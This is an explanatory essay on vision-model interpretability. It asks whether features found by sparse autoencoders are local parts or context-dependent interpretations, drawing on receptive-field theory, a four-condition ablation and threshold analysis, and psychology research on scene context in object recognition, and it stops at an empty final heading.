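# Are Vision-Model Concepts Local Parts or Context-Dependent Interpretations?

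## Features, hotspots and the question a crop is meant to answer

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and produces an output such as a label, a match with a caption or an outline of each object. On the way it computes many intermediate quantities, and interpretability researchers try to say in ordinary words what individual ones respond to. They usually run many images through the model, cut out the image regions where a chosen quantity is highest, and look at these crops. If nearly all the crops contain a dog's ear, they label the quantity a "dog ear" detector.

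The method assumes that the crop contains whatever made the quantity high. This is true for some quantities, but for others the cause lies partly or entirely in the rest of the image. The crop then shows where the signal appeared, which may be some distance from its source. The crops can look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires experiments on the image. Describing those experiments requires some vocabulary.

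Here, a *feature* is a quantity inside a vision model that is high for some images or image regions and low for others. A *concept* is the meaning a person gives to a feature, such as "dog ear".

### From pixels to a grid of vectors

An image file is a grid with three numbers (red, green and blue) at each pixel. In a convolutional neural network, or CNN, a convolutional layer slides a small window, often 3 by 3 positions, across this grid. At each stop, it multiplies the numbers inside the window by a fixed set of learned weights and adds up the products. These sums form a new grid. The layer uses many sets of weights, so every position in the new grid holds a list of numbers, called a vector. The next layer repeats the operation on the new grid. Some layers move the window two positions at a time, which halves the grid's width and height. ResNet-50, a standard CNN, turns a photograph of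 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid, and each of the 49 vectors still has a position in the grid, such as the third row and second column.

A vision transformer, or ViT, produces a similar grid by a different method. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut an image of H by W pixels into squares of P by P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² squares. A 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel squares gives a 14 by 14 grid, so N is 196. Each square holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The model multiplies these by a learned matrix to get a vector, then adds a learned position embedding, a vector that encodes the square's location, to produce a *patch token*. The model also has a class token, which starts with no image content and comes to hold a summary of the image for classification.

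The layers that follow alternate between steps that process each token separately and steps of self-attention, which mix tokens. For every token, self-attention computes three vectors, a query q, a key k and a value v. It then forms a table of weights

A = softmax(q kᵀ / √D_h)

where D_h is the length of a query vector. The entry A_ij lies between 0 and 1, and each row sums to 1. Token i receives the sum of A_ij v_j over all tokens j, and the layer adds this to what token i already held. Several such operations, called heads, run side by side. No term in the formula limits how far apart i and j may be. The top-left square can contribute to the bottom-right token in the very first attention layer, whereas a first layer of 3 by 3 convolution mixes only neighbouring pixels.

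CNNs and ViTs process images differently, but both produce vectors with positions on a grid. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) treats a CNN position and a ViT token as the same unit of analysis. The exception is the ViT's class token, which has no position in the image and therefore no region to crop.

### Features and activation maps

The simplest feature is one entry of these vectors, a single neuron. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, though, so researchers may prefer a weighted sum of entries, which amounts to a direction in the space of vectors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns a large dictionary of such directions. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, write it as follows, with x the vector at one position:

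h = W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc

f(x) = ReLU(h)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first two lines are the encoder. W_enc has one row per feature, so h contains one score per feature. ReLU replaces every negative score with zero, so each feature's activation is either zero or positive. The third line is the decoder, which rebuilds x as a sum of the columns of W_dec, each multiplied by its feature's activation. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the size of f(x). The penalty pushes most features to zero on any given patch. One of the SAEs that Stevens and colleagues trained has 24,576 features for the 768-entry activation vectors of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions.

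Other SAEs enforce sparsity by limiting the number of active features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the k highest activations for each vector and sets the others to zero. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) uses a variant that keeps the n × k highest activations in a batch of n vectors, with k = 30, so a token has 30 active features on average. How an SAE enforces sparsity affects the measurements described below.

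The encoder takes one vector at a time. Applying it at every position of the grid gives a value for each feature at each position. One feature's values across all positions form its *activation map* for the image, which has 196 numbers in the case of the 14 by 14 grid. The *hotspot* is the region where the map is highest, and the crop shows this region. Everything else in the image is the *surround*. *Context* is the content of the surround that bears on how to interpret the hotspot, such as the scene, nearby objects or the rest of the same object. *Background*, by contrast, is the part of an image outside a labelled object. If a feature fires on the grass behind a dog, its hotspot is in the background and the dog is in the surround.

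### Why the position of a feature need not be the position of its cause

The encoder takes only the vector at position p, but after a few layers that vector usually depends on pixels elsewhere in the image as well as those at p. The activation at p may therefore reflect more than the pixels at p.

For a CNN one can work out exactly which pixels could possibly matter. This region is the *theoretical receptive field*. For a plain stack of L layers, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width r as

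r = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1), summed over l = 1 to L

where k_l is the width of the window in layer l and s_l is the step by which the window moves. Three layers with windows 3 wide and steps of 1 give 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels. Larger steps multiply, so the width grows quickly in real networks: 212 pixels for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,027 for ResNet-101. On a 224-pixel image, then, every position in the last grid of ResNet-50 could depend on every pixel. The familiar contrast between local CNNs and global transformers is, as a statement about possible influence, true of early layers only.

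Most pixels in a unit's theoretical receptive field have little impact on it. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines the *effective receptive field* as the region of pixels with a non-negligible impact on a unit, measured by the derivative of the unit with respect to each pixel. This region is smaller than the theoretical field because pixels near the centre reach the unit by more paths than pixels near the edge. In the stack of three layers just mentioned, the seven pixels along one dimension reach the output by 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the centre pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one. With more layers, the profile approaches a bell curve whose width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to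 the number of layers. The proof covers idealised networks, but measurements on a trained network broadly agree with it. In a ResNet that Luo and colleagues trained to segment street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 by 505 pixels, and the effective field had a diameter of about 100 pixels before training and almost 150 after. Treated as a disc, the effective field after training covers about 7 per cent of the theoretical field's area.

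(The terms are not uniform in the literature. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, call the region that can possibly influence a unit its "effective receptive field", which is the theoretical field in the sense used here.)

A ViT's theoretical receptive field is the whole image from the first attention layer on, so it is uninformative. Dosovitskiy and colleagues instead computed the average distance to the patches each head gives weight to. Even in the lowest layers, some heads spread their weight over most of the image, while others gave weight mainly to nearby patches. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) found the same mixture in low layers and only long-range heads in the highest ones. It also found that large models trained only on the smaller ImageNet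 dataset did not develop short-range heads in early layers and performed much worse. *Teaching Matters* (2022) found that attention range also depends on the training task. Models that learn by reconstructing hidden parts of images keep both short-range and long-range heads in their later layers, whereas models trained with labels or by contrasting images have only long-range heads at the end.

Position still matters in a ViT. Each layer adds its result to what the token already held, so information from the token's own patch can pass directly to every later layer. Raghu and colleagues found that effective receptive fields became much more global midway through the network but still depended strongly on the token's own patch. The dependence was far weaker when they measured it before the layer's result was added to the token. *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using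 Effective Receptive Fields* (2023) puts more emphasis on the token's own patch, which stands out in ViT-B while the other patches contribute slightly. The spread is wider in the larger ViT-L, but only after training.

These findings are somewhat reassuring for anyone who names features from crops, but Raghu and colleagues averaged over all channels and 32 images, and an average over channels is a poor guide to any one feature. The activation at a grid position can depend mostly on its own patch and still carry, in one direction out of thousands, information from the far side of the image. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a feature they call "Despair" whose hotspot was on bare floor, although spilled pills elsewhere in the image caused it to activate. We cannot infer from the architecture how common such cases are.

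### Two readings of the same crop

Suppose the crops for a feature all show dogs. Ro and colleagues point out that the label "dog" fits two quite different features, one that responds to a local texture such as fur and one that integrates evidence from the whole animal. More generally, a feature may detect a part, texture or colour visible in the hotspot, or it may mark an interpretation of the hotspot that depends on the surrounding image. For example, it may mark a patch as fur *of a dog*, or a dark round thing as a wheel because there is a car above it.

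Kim, Kim and colleagues, who annotated about 6,600 SAE features by hand across all the layers of three ViTs, give examples that seem to fall on either side. A feature in the first layer seems as local as a feature can be. It fires on L-shaped corners that sit inside one patch, but does not fire when the same corner straddles several patches. A feature a few layers later fires on the foreheads of various animals, even though the foreheads look very different. This suggests that the feature depends on context, since a small square of brown fur is a forehead because it has eyes below it and ears above. But consistent hotspots cannot establish this, because foreheads may share some curvature or shading that is still visible in the crop.

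Some features fit neither reading. The same team found position detectors, which fire at particular rows, columns or patches of the grid. The position embedding causes them to fire, and the content of the hotspot and its surroundings has little effect.

### What makes a feature fire and what the feature does

A second confusion, easier to clear up in principle, is between what in the image makes a feature fire and what the feature then does to the model's output. Both are causal questions, and papers make the confusion worse by using the word "causal" for both.

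Stevens and colleagues test how a feature affects the model's output. They encode a vector x into features, compute the reconstruction x̂ and set aside the error x − x̂. Then they change one feature's activation, decode the altered features, add the error back and pass the result to the part of the model that produces the answer. In one application, they altered features that seemed to stand for markings on a bird, and the predicted species changed accordingly. This is good evidence that the classifier uses those features, but not that the pixels of the markings made them fire. The edit changes a feature's activation after it has been computed and leaves the image unchanged, so editing a feature that fired on any patch next to that species' head could have had the same effect.

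Han, Kim and Kwak also speak of causes, but they mean the image patches that drive a feature's activation. Identifying those patches does not show how the feature affects the output either, since a feature may respond to exactly what its crop shows and have no influence on the predicted class. Kim, Kim and colleagues therefore estimate influence on the class score separately. They multiply the difference between a feature's activation and its median over the dataset by a gradient, which approximates the effect of resetting the feature to that median. The comparison below addresses only whether a crop shows what in the image causes the activation.

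### Four versions of one image

Take an image in which a feature fires strongly, and mark the hotspot. Now make three altered copies: one that keeps the hotspot and removes the surround, one that removes the hotspot and keeps the surround, and one that removes both. Run all four images through the model and record the activation each time *at the grid position where the hotspot was in the original*. (If one took the highest value anywhere on the map, a copy could score well because the feature had found something else to fire on.) Write the results as

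- a(H,S), with hotspot and surround both present,
- a(H,0), with the hotspot alone,
- a(0,S), with the surround alone,
- a(0,0), with neither.

Removing part of an image means filling the space with something neutral, but the filler can also disturb the model. This section assumes for now that it does not.

The *hotspot's share* is the part of the activation that the hotspot can produce by itself:

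[a(H,0) − a(0,0)] / [a(H,S) − a(0,0)]

Its numerator has a precedent in Archipelago, an earlier method that *H-Sets* (2026) describes. Archipelago scores a group of inputs by putting the group into a neutral baseline and subtracting the model's output for the baseline alone. Archipelago applies this subtraction to a classifier's output, while the numerator here applies it to a feature.

The *interaction* is what remains when the separate contributions of hotspot and surround do not add up to the whole:

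a(H,S) − a(H,0) − a(0,S) + a(0,0)

Three invented cases show how the numbers behave.

| Invented case | a(H,S) | a(H,0) | a(0,S) | a(0,0) | Hotspot's share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Driven by the surround | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Needs both | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 6 |

In the local case, the crop would reproduce nearly all of the activation, so it is sensible to name the feature from the crop. In the case driven by the surround, the feature would still fire at 9 if the hotspot were blank. The last case best fits the idea of an interpretation, because the hotspot alone yields 3, the surround alone yields 1, and the other 6 appear only when the two occur together.

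Recording all four values is useful even when the crop strongly activates the feature. Another invented feature might have activations of 10 for the full image, 9 for the hotspot alone, 9 for the surround alone and 0 with neither. The hotspot's share is 0.9, as in the local case, but the interaction is −8. Someone who tested only the crop would have called this feature local and missed that the surround alone activates it just as strongly. A position detector might instead have an activation of about 8 in all four conditions. If the values are all exactly 8, the share is undefined because its denominator is zero, which is the right result for a feature that doesn't depend on image content.

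The share also depends on the size of the crop. A larger crop counts more of the surrounding evidence as part of the hotspot, so the feature looks more local even though the model hasn't changed. This makes a share hard to interpret without the crop size.

### The threshold trap

The interaction cannot separate features that combine hotspot and surround from features that only add them up if it is computed from activations alone. In another invented example, the hotspot supplies 7 units of evidence and the surround supplies 4, the two are added, and the feature fires only to the extent that the total exceeds 6.

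| | Both | Hotspot only | Surround only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total evidence | 11 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Score (evidence minus 6) | 5 | 1 | −2 | −6 |
| Activation | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The activations give an interaction of 5 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 4, most of the feature's value. All of it comes from the threshold cutting off the negative scores, since by construction nothing in the example combines hotspot and surround. Someone using only the activations would wrongly report that the feature needs both together. The activations also understate the hotspot's share, giving 1/5, or 0.2, although the hotspot supplied 7 of the 11 units of evidence, about 0.64.

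Recording the score before the threshold, as well as the activation, fixes this. For an SAE of the kind Stevens and colleagues use, this score is the feature's entry in h, before ReLU, and the learned offset b_enc can stand in for the −6. Calculated from the scores, the interaction is 5 − 1 + 2 − 6 = 0 and the share is 7/11, as it should be. Recording the scores is even more important for SAEs that keep only the k highest, because their threshold moves. Removing the surround also changes the scores of other features at that position, and if those rise, a feature's activation can drop to zero even though its own score hasn't changed.

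This trap is common in fields that measure something through a nonlinear readout. *Discourse on measurement* gives an example from memory research, where two experimental conditions may have purely additive effects on the strength of a memory and still appear to interact in the probability of recall. *Covariation between Spike and LFP Modulations Revealed with Focal and Asynchronous Stimulation* describes a closer parallel in the primary visual cortex. A stimulus outside a cell's receptive field evokes no spikes by definition, but recordings from inside the cell show that it does change the voltage below the firing threshold, so anyone who counted only spikes would put the surround's contribution at zero.

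An interaction in the activations is not always an artefact. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a paper on genes and environments, shows that any nonlinear rescaling of an additive quantity will create interactions, given enough data, but that interactions in which an effect changes sign survive every rescaling that preserves order. In images, an example would be a hotspot that raises the score from 2 to 10 when the surround is present but lowers it from 4 to 1 on a blank canvas. Applying a threshold to additive evidence cannot produce this reversal.

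Without a reversal, an interaction that remains in the score before the threshold shows that the network combined hotspot and surround somewhere upstream of the feature, but not what kind of combination this was. The interaction may come from attention weights or another nonlinear step between the pixels and the score, for reasons unrelated to recognising a forehead.

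## How people use scene context to recognise objects

Psychologists ran this kind of test on people decades before anyone ran it on networks. They kept the picture of an object fixed, changed its surroundings and recorded whether people could still name the object. They measured people's reports rather than activations, and these can be hard to interpret because someone who sees a farm and a pale blob may answer "pig" without having seen a pig. Much of this literature is a dispute about how to distinguish such guesses from cases where the farm helped someone see the pig better.

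### Scenes that mislead and scenes in pieces

In 1975 Stephen Palmer showed people a line drawing of a scene and then, very briefly, a drawing of a single object. A summary for students by ShortCutsTV (2017) lists four conditions: the object belonged in the scene, did not belong, did not belong but resembled something that would, or appeared with no scene before it. For example, people can mistake a mailbox for a loaf of bread after seeing a kitchen. People named the object correctly most often after a fitting scene and least often after an unfitting one, with the no-scene condition in between. Their confidence depended on how much the object they named looked like the one on the screen. The scene hardly affected their confidence, so a confident answer could still have been influenced by the scene.

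*Context in Object and Scene Perception* (Davenport, 2005) reports that Palmer's scenes stayed on the screen for two seconds, which is ample time to form an expectation. Irving Biederman had already shown object and scene together in 1972. He cut a photograph of a scene into six sections and rearranged five of them, leaving the section with the target object in place. People who glimpsed the jumbled version were worse at identifying the target than people who glimpsed the coherent one, even when they knew in advance where to look and what to look for. One would want to test a vision model's feature in much the same way, because the pixels in the target's section and most of the material around it stay the same while the arrangement changes.

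But jumbling a scene can put objects in the air, at the wrong size for their neighbours and in places where they never occur, all at once. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, separated these changes by drawing scenes in which a single object broke one or more of five relations to its setting. They made 247 scenes from 17 backgrounds and 42 objects. On each trial, one of 96 students read the name of an object and then saw a scene for 150 milliseconds, too short a time to move their eyes to a second place. A mask of random lines then appeared, with a dot marking where an object had been. The student said "yes" if that object matched the name and "no" otherwise.

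Accuracy on a task like this has two sides, the hit rate H (how often people say "yes" when the object matches) and the false-alarm rate F (how often they say "yes" when it doesn't). Psychologists combine them into a measure of sensitivity,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who says "yes" equally often in both cases has a d′ of zero, however often that is.

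The table shows d′ for each kind of violation, corrected for the object's size, its distance from the point of fixation and how much nearby lines camouflaged it.

| Relation broken | Example with a fire hydrant | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hydrant on a pavement | 1.70 |
| Interposition | The building behind shows through it | 1.77 |
| Probability | It stands in a kitchen | 1.42 |
| Support | It floats | 1.24 |
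| Position | It stands on top of a mailbox in a street | 1.05 |
| Size | It is larger than a building | 0.61 |

Before any correction, students missed 24.9 per cent of objects in normal positions and 45.0 per cent of objects that violated a relation. Sensitivity fell from 1.62 with no violations to 1.14 with one, 0.78 with two and 0.54 with three.

The comparison between Probability and Position matters most for vision models. A hydrant on a mailbox is in the right kind of scene, a street, but it was at least as hard to detect as a hydrant in a kitchen. So people were using the arrangement of objects as well as the type of scene. An experimenter who only swaps streets for kitchens will miss the effect of arrangement, in people or in a network.

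Biederman and colleagues also tested objects that were in their normal place while something else in the scene was not, such as a hydrant on the pavement below a floating sofa. These "innocent bystanders" were as easy to detect as objects in normal scenes. This seems to conflict with the jumbling result, where the target was also a bystander. The researchers guessed that the number of violations matters, because a street with one floating sofa is still recognisable as a street, but with enough violations the picture becomes a collection of unrelated objects. If so, disrupting a small part of the surround can leave recognition unaffected even when the surround as a whole contributes to it.

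### Fitting backgrounds, unfitting backgrounds and none

Vision models process photographs, which differ from line drawings of wide scenes with many small objects. Jodi Davenport and Mary Potter's 2004 experiments, which form a chapter of Davenport's thesis, used 28 colour photographs, each with one prominent object pasted into a background. In the matching versions, for example, a zebra stood on an African plain and a sofa stood in a living room. Davenport and Potter swapped the two objects to make the mismatched versions, keeping the sizes plausible and the objects resting on surfaces. Each picture appeared for 80 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and participants typed what they had seen. Each experiment had twelve participants, none of whom saw any object or background twice.

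| Proportion correct | In a fitting picture | In an unfitting picture | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Naming the background | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The first two columns show the *scene consistency effect* for both objects and backgrounds. People named the sofa better in the living room, and named the living room better when it contained a sofa instead of a zebra. The effect persisted when people had to report both the object and the background. Accuracy, averaged over the two, was 0.69 when they fit together and 0.54 when they didn't.

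The last column shows that people named objects best with no background. Both kinds of background made objects harder to name, unfitting ones more so. Without the no-background condition, the results would have suggested that a fitting background helps. Davenport suggests that an object on plain white benefits from a clear outline, which is plausible because people don't have to separate it from a background. The white canvas therefore both removes context and makes the object easier to pick out, and the experiment can't show how much each contributes. When people named backgrounds instead, they did about as well with empty ones as with ones containing a fitting object, so the difficulty with unfitting objects came from the mismatch.

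Biederman and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment by Klatsky, Teitelbaum, Mezzanotte and Biederman that compared normal scenes, scenes with violations and objects alone in the detection task. Violations impaired detection, and a normal scene helped slightly, but only when nearby lines did not camouflage the object. Whether a fitting scene helps detection, or just impairs it less than a violation does, seems to depend on the pictures.

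Context also includes other objects, and studies disagree about how much these matter apart from the background. Boyce, Pollatsek and Rayner (1989) found that a fitting background made objects easier to detect whether or not the other objects in it fitted. Davenport (2007) found that people reported two related objects more accurately than two unrelated ones, independently of the background. In *Spatial context in recognition*, Bar and Ullman (1996) found that people recognised individual objects faster and with fewer errors when the objects were in proper rather than improper positions relative to one another.

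### Do people see better, or guess better?

Biederman and colleagues anticipated the objection that students were guessing. A student who only half-saw the object at the dot might notice something odd there and say "no" for that reason. This would produce more misses for objects that break a relation, but also fewer false alarms when the dot marks such an object. False alarms instead rose slightly, by 2.7 percentage points.

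This check doesn't catch another kind of guess, one based on whether the object *named beforehand* suits the scene. In the same data, when a kitchen scene contained neither object, students were more likely to say "yes" wrongly after reading "frying pan" than after reading "truck". Biederman and colleagues acknowledged that this could be guessing. Hollingworth and Henderson (1998) argued in *Does consistent scene context facilitate object perception?* that such guessing could account for the apparent gain in sensitivity, because the 1982 analysis had averaged false alarms over names that suited the scene and names that didn't.

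To see how the averaging distorts the results, suppose people are equally sensitive in both conditions but more willing to say "yes" when the named object fits the scene.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ from own false alarms | d′ from averaged false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name suits the scene | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | 1.52 |
| Name does not suit it | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 1.20 |

Using the average false-alarm rate of 25 per cent in both rows makes a difference in willingness to say yes look like a difference in sensitivity. Hollingworth and Henderson repeated the original experiment and found the consistency effect when they calculated d′ from the average false-alarm rate, but not when they used separate rates.

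Hollingworth and Henderson then changed the task so that guessing from the scene would not help. People saw a scene without being given an object's name first, then chose which of two objects it had contained. Either both objects fitted the scene or neither did. After a farm, for example, the choice might be between a chicken and a pig. Someone who had noticed only the setting would be right half the time, whether it was a farm or a street. Any advantage for objects that fitted the scene would therefore have to come from people having seen more of the object. But in one experiment the scene made no difference, and in another people did better when the object did not fit. They concluded that the visual system identifies objects without using knowledge about scenes.

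Davenport raises several objections to the design. In the unfitting pictures the test was always about the odd object, whereas in the fitting pictures it could be about any of several objects, so participants had a reason to attend to whatever looked out of place. The same objects and scenes also recurred many times. Finally, participants chose between only two options, so someone who saw something vaguely bird-like could pick "chicken" over "pig" without recognising a chicken.

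Auckland, Cave and Donnelly, in *Nontarget objects can influence perceptual processes during object recognition*, point to something more basic. The two options came from the same contextual group, so the scene influenced both in a similar way. A little algebra shows why this matters. Let E be the evidence from the object's own pixels and S the scene, and assume that a pig looks the same wherever it stands. By Bayes' rule, the odds of pig against chicken are

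P(pig | E, S) / P(chicken | E, S) = [P(E | pig) / P(E | chicken)] × [P(pig | S) / P(chicken | S)]

On a farm the last ratio is near 1, so the scene drops out of the formula. This would happen even if the visual system used the scene automatically, before the person was aware of anything, because the automatic use of a likelihood and a deliberate guess enter the formula in the same place. The forced-choice results therefore show that the scene did not sharpen the evidence E in those experiments, but they cannot show that it had no part in turning E into a percept. Separating sensitivity from bias does not settle this either, because some biases are perceptual. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer, which shifts people's criterion without changing their sensitivity (d′).

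Later experiments tried to measure deliberate guessing directly. Davenport and Potter had people type the object's name without any options to choose from, and counted how often they typed something that fit the background instead, such as "sofa" for a zebra in a living room. This happened once in 168 trials, but for each such error they still subtracted a correct answer from the condition where object and background matched. The correction accounts for people who saw only the background, but not for people who saw a white blob in an Arctic scene and reasoned that it must be an igloo.

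Davenport also tested whether people infer the object from the background after the picture has gone. If they do, a fitting scene should still help when the object and scene appear separately. Sixteen people saw an object on a mottled, colourful background and a scene without the object, each for 80 milliseconds and half a second apart, in either order. They named 64 per cent of objects when the scene fitted and 63 per cent when it didn't. Another sixteen saw the object and scene in a single picture, plus a picture of mottled colours. They named 65 per cent of objects when the scene fitted and 57 per cent when it didn't.

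This is reasonable evidence against deliberate reasoning, but the result is fragile. The effect in the combined pictures appeared when the scene came first but not when the mottled picture did, and Davenport has no firm explanation. Palmer, however, found an effect of a scene shown separately, using a two-second preview. Perhaps people can use a scene in advance if they have time to take it in. If so, 80 milliseconds and a mask may not have given them enough time to start reasoning.

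The same figures suggest that most of the consistency effect in these photographs comes from unfitting scenes making objects harder to recognise, rather than fitting scenes making them easier. People named 63 or 64 per cent of objects against the mottled background, which was meant to make objects about as hard to pick out as in a natural scene. The figure was about the same in a fitting scene, but 57 per cent in an unfitting one. However, the comparison is between different groups of people, and the separate picture may have distracted them.

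Researchers can study recognition by tracking eye movements, without asking people to report what they saw. De Graef, Christiaens and d'Ydewalle had people search drawings for meaningless object-like shapes, so they had no reason to name or remember the real objects. People still looked longer at objects that did not fit the scene, but only after looking at several other places in it, which is late for an effect on the first impression. Biederman and colleagues also point out that people keep looking at an odd object after recognising it because it is odd, so a longer look does not necessarily mean slower recognition.

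The consistency effect has been replicated with new photographs, and overlap in shape or simple visual features between object and scene does not explain it. *Does object view influence the scene consistency effect?* (2015) reproduced it and added a condition in which objects appeared from unusual angles that made them hard to recognise. The background made more difference to these than to objects seen from a familiar angle. Researchers continued to debate what the effect means, and Yao (2011), in *The Scene Superiority Effect*, was still designing experiments to address the response-bias challenge. Behavioural experiments alone have not settled at what stage the scene influences recognition.

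### Context in the brain's response to ambiguous pixels

Brain recordings avoid part of the problem because participants don't have to choose a word. In *Contextually Evoked Object-Specific Responses in Human Visual Cortex* (2004), Cox, Meyers and Sinha blurred people's heads in photographs until no facial features remained, then measured activity in the fusiform face area, a patch of cortex that responds more to faces than to other things. The area responded strongly when the blur was where a head belongs on a body, and more weakly when the blur was misplaced or when the blur or body appeared alone.

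This is the closest human parallel to a feature whose crop misleads, because a researcher who cropped the region the response seemed to be about would find a smudge. The response also needed both elements in the right arrangement, as in the invented "needs both" case in the previous section.

Brandman and Peelen made that comparison directly in *Interaction between Scene and Object Processing Revealed by Human fMRI and MEG Decoding* (2017). They degraded photographs of animals and inanimate objects until these were hard to recognise on their own. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two categories using brain activity recorded while people viewed clear, isolated objects, and tested it on activity evoked by degraded objects in scenes, degraded objects alone, and scenes with the object removed. In object-selective cortex, the category information for the degraded object in its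 scene exceeded the sum of the information for the object alone and the scene alone. The earlier warning about thresholds applies here too, since a classifier's output is an indirect measure of the evidence in the cortex. But because the classifier was trained on clear, isolated objects, the result can't be explained by it having learned to recognise the scenes.

Recordings of the brain's magnetic field showed this gain about 320 milliseconds after the picture appeared. This agrees with an electrical study by Ganis and Kutas, summarised by Davenport, in which responses to objects that did and did not fit the scene differed only between 300 and 500 milliseconds. The difference resembled the one that a word produces when its meaning does not fit the sentence. Both results suggest that context affects interpretation fairly late and does not alter the earliest analysis of edges and colours.

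How could a scene help identify an object if the brain must first identify the objects to know the scene? Moshe Bar's account of 2004 answers that the brain doesn't have to. A blurred version of an image, containing only its coarse light and dark areas (its low spatial frequencies), is often enough to tell a beach from a street. In Bar's model this blurred version feeds two processes at the same time:

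1. The coarse layout of the whole picture activates a "context frame" in the parahippocampal cortex. The frame holds what such places usually contain and where.
2. The coarse shape of the object activates a set of candidates in the prefrontal cortex. An L-shaped thing with a handle could be a hairdryer or a drill.
3. Both sets reach the inferior temporal cortex, and their intersection picks out the object. In a bathroom only the hairdryer remains.

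If the model is right, context should matter most when an object's shape fits several candidates. The 2015 study's results with unusual viewing angles fit this prediction, as does Bar and Ullman's second main result, that an unambiguous object helps people identify an ambiguous one next to it.

One difficulty, which Davenport observes, is that the model explains how backgrounds help people recognise objects but not how objects help them recognise backgrounds, though she found both effects in her own data. Another is that a quick first impression can be wrong. *Object Recognition's Garden Path* argues that if the blurred image leads someone to see one object where there are two, every candidate that follows from that impression must also be wrong. In that case, a coarse first pass would slow recognition down.

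### How little of an image people need

The evidence so far doesn't imply that people *usually* need the surroundings to recognise an object. In *Atoms of Recognition in Human and Computer Vision* (2016), Ullman, Assif, Fetaya and Harari looked for the smallest crops from which people can still recognise an object. They started with ten photographs, such as an eagle, a car and a horse, and cut each into smaller and smaller pieces. They made five slightly smaller versions of each piece that at least half the viewers recognised, trimming at a corner for four and lowering the resolution for the fifth. A crop counted as minimal if at least half the viewers recognised it but fewer than half recognised each of its five smaller versions. The study needed many people, more than 14,000 of them online, because someone who has already seen the eagle will recognise it in later fragments.

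The minimal crops averaged about 15 by 15 samples. People could recognise these objects, at least, from a bit of a horse's body or a corner of a car, without seeing the surrounding scene.

However, trimming a minimal crop by a barely noticeable amount could turn a picture that nearly everyone recognised into one that almost nobody did. Viewers who recognised a minimal crop could also point out parts inside it that would have meant nothing in isolation, so context operates inside the crop as well. A hotspot crop that is slightly too tight might lose the activation for the same reason, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the cause was far from the hotspot.

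The networks Ullman and colleagues tested were less accurate than people on the minimal crops, but their accuracy changed much less between a minimal crop and its descendants. Ullman and colleagues interpreted this as a difference between human and machine vision. Funke, Borowski and colleagues questioned the comparison in *Five Points to Check When Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2021). The crops were minimal for people, so people were bound to be near their limit on them, but the networks were not necessarily near theirs. When Funke and colleagues used the same procedure to find minimal crops for a network, its accuracy also dropped sharply.

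### People and models on the same pictures

A fair comparison of how people and models use context must therefore test both with the same manipulations and allow for their different limits. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman did this on a large scale in *Putting Visual Object Recognition in Context* (2020). They asked people and networks to name a marked object in a photograph, and changed one property of its surroundings at a time: how much was visible, how sharp it was, whether the layout was intact, whether the scene fitted the object, or when the scene appeared relative to the object. People gained most from the surroundings when the object was small, which again fits the idea that context makes up for missing detail.

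Zhang and colleagues also built a network that processes the object and its surroundings in two separate streams and combines them over several steps. It came close to human accuracy in many of the conditions without retraining for each one, and its gains from context varied with image properties much as people's did. This shows that such an architecture can reproduce the human pattern, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, which have no separate stream to mark where the object ends and the context begins.

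Pasting objects into photographs gives limited control, so Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues rendered rooms in a 3D simulator for *When Pigs Fly* (2021). Using 36 categories of household object, they could lift an object into the air, put it in a room where it does not belong, or change its size, while leaving everything else the same. These changes correspond to Support, Probability and Size in the 1982 list, now in full colour and with correct shadows. Standard recognition models performed worse than people when objects were out of context. A transformer in which the object's representation attends to the surroundings matched human performance on the new images and outperformed the standard models on other out-of-context collections.

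Similar accuracy is weak evidence of similar processing. A person and a network might both lose ten percentage points of accuracy when a cup floats, the person because a floating cup is implausible and the network because the wall behind the cup has a different texture from a table. The comparisons also measure only final answers. A network may label an object correctly in an odd scene even though individual features inside it depend heavily on that scene, or mislabel the object even though individual features barely depend on the scene. Researchers can therefore use human data to choose which manipulations to try on a feature, but not to predict the results.

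### What to carry over to a test of a feature

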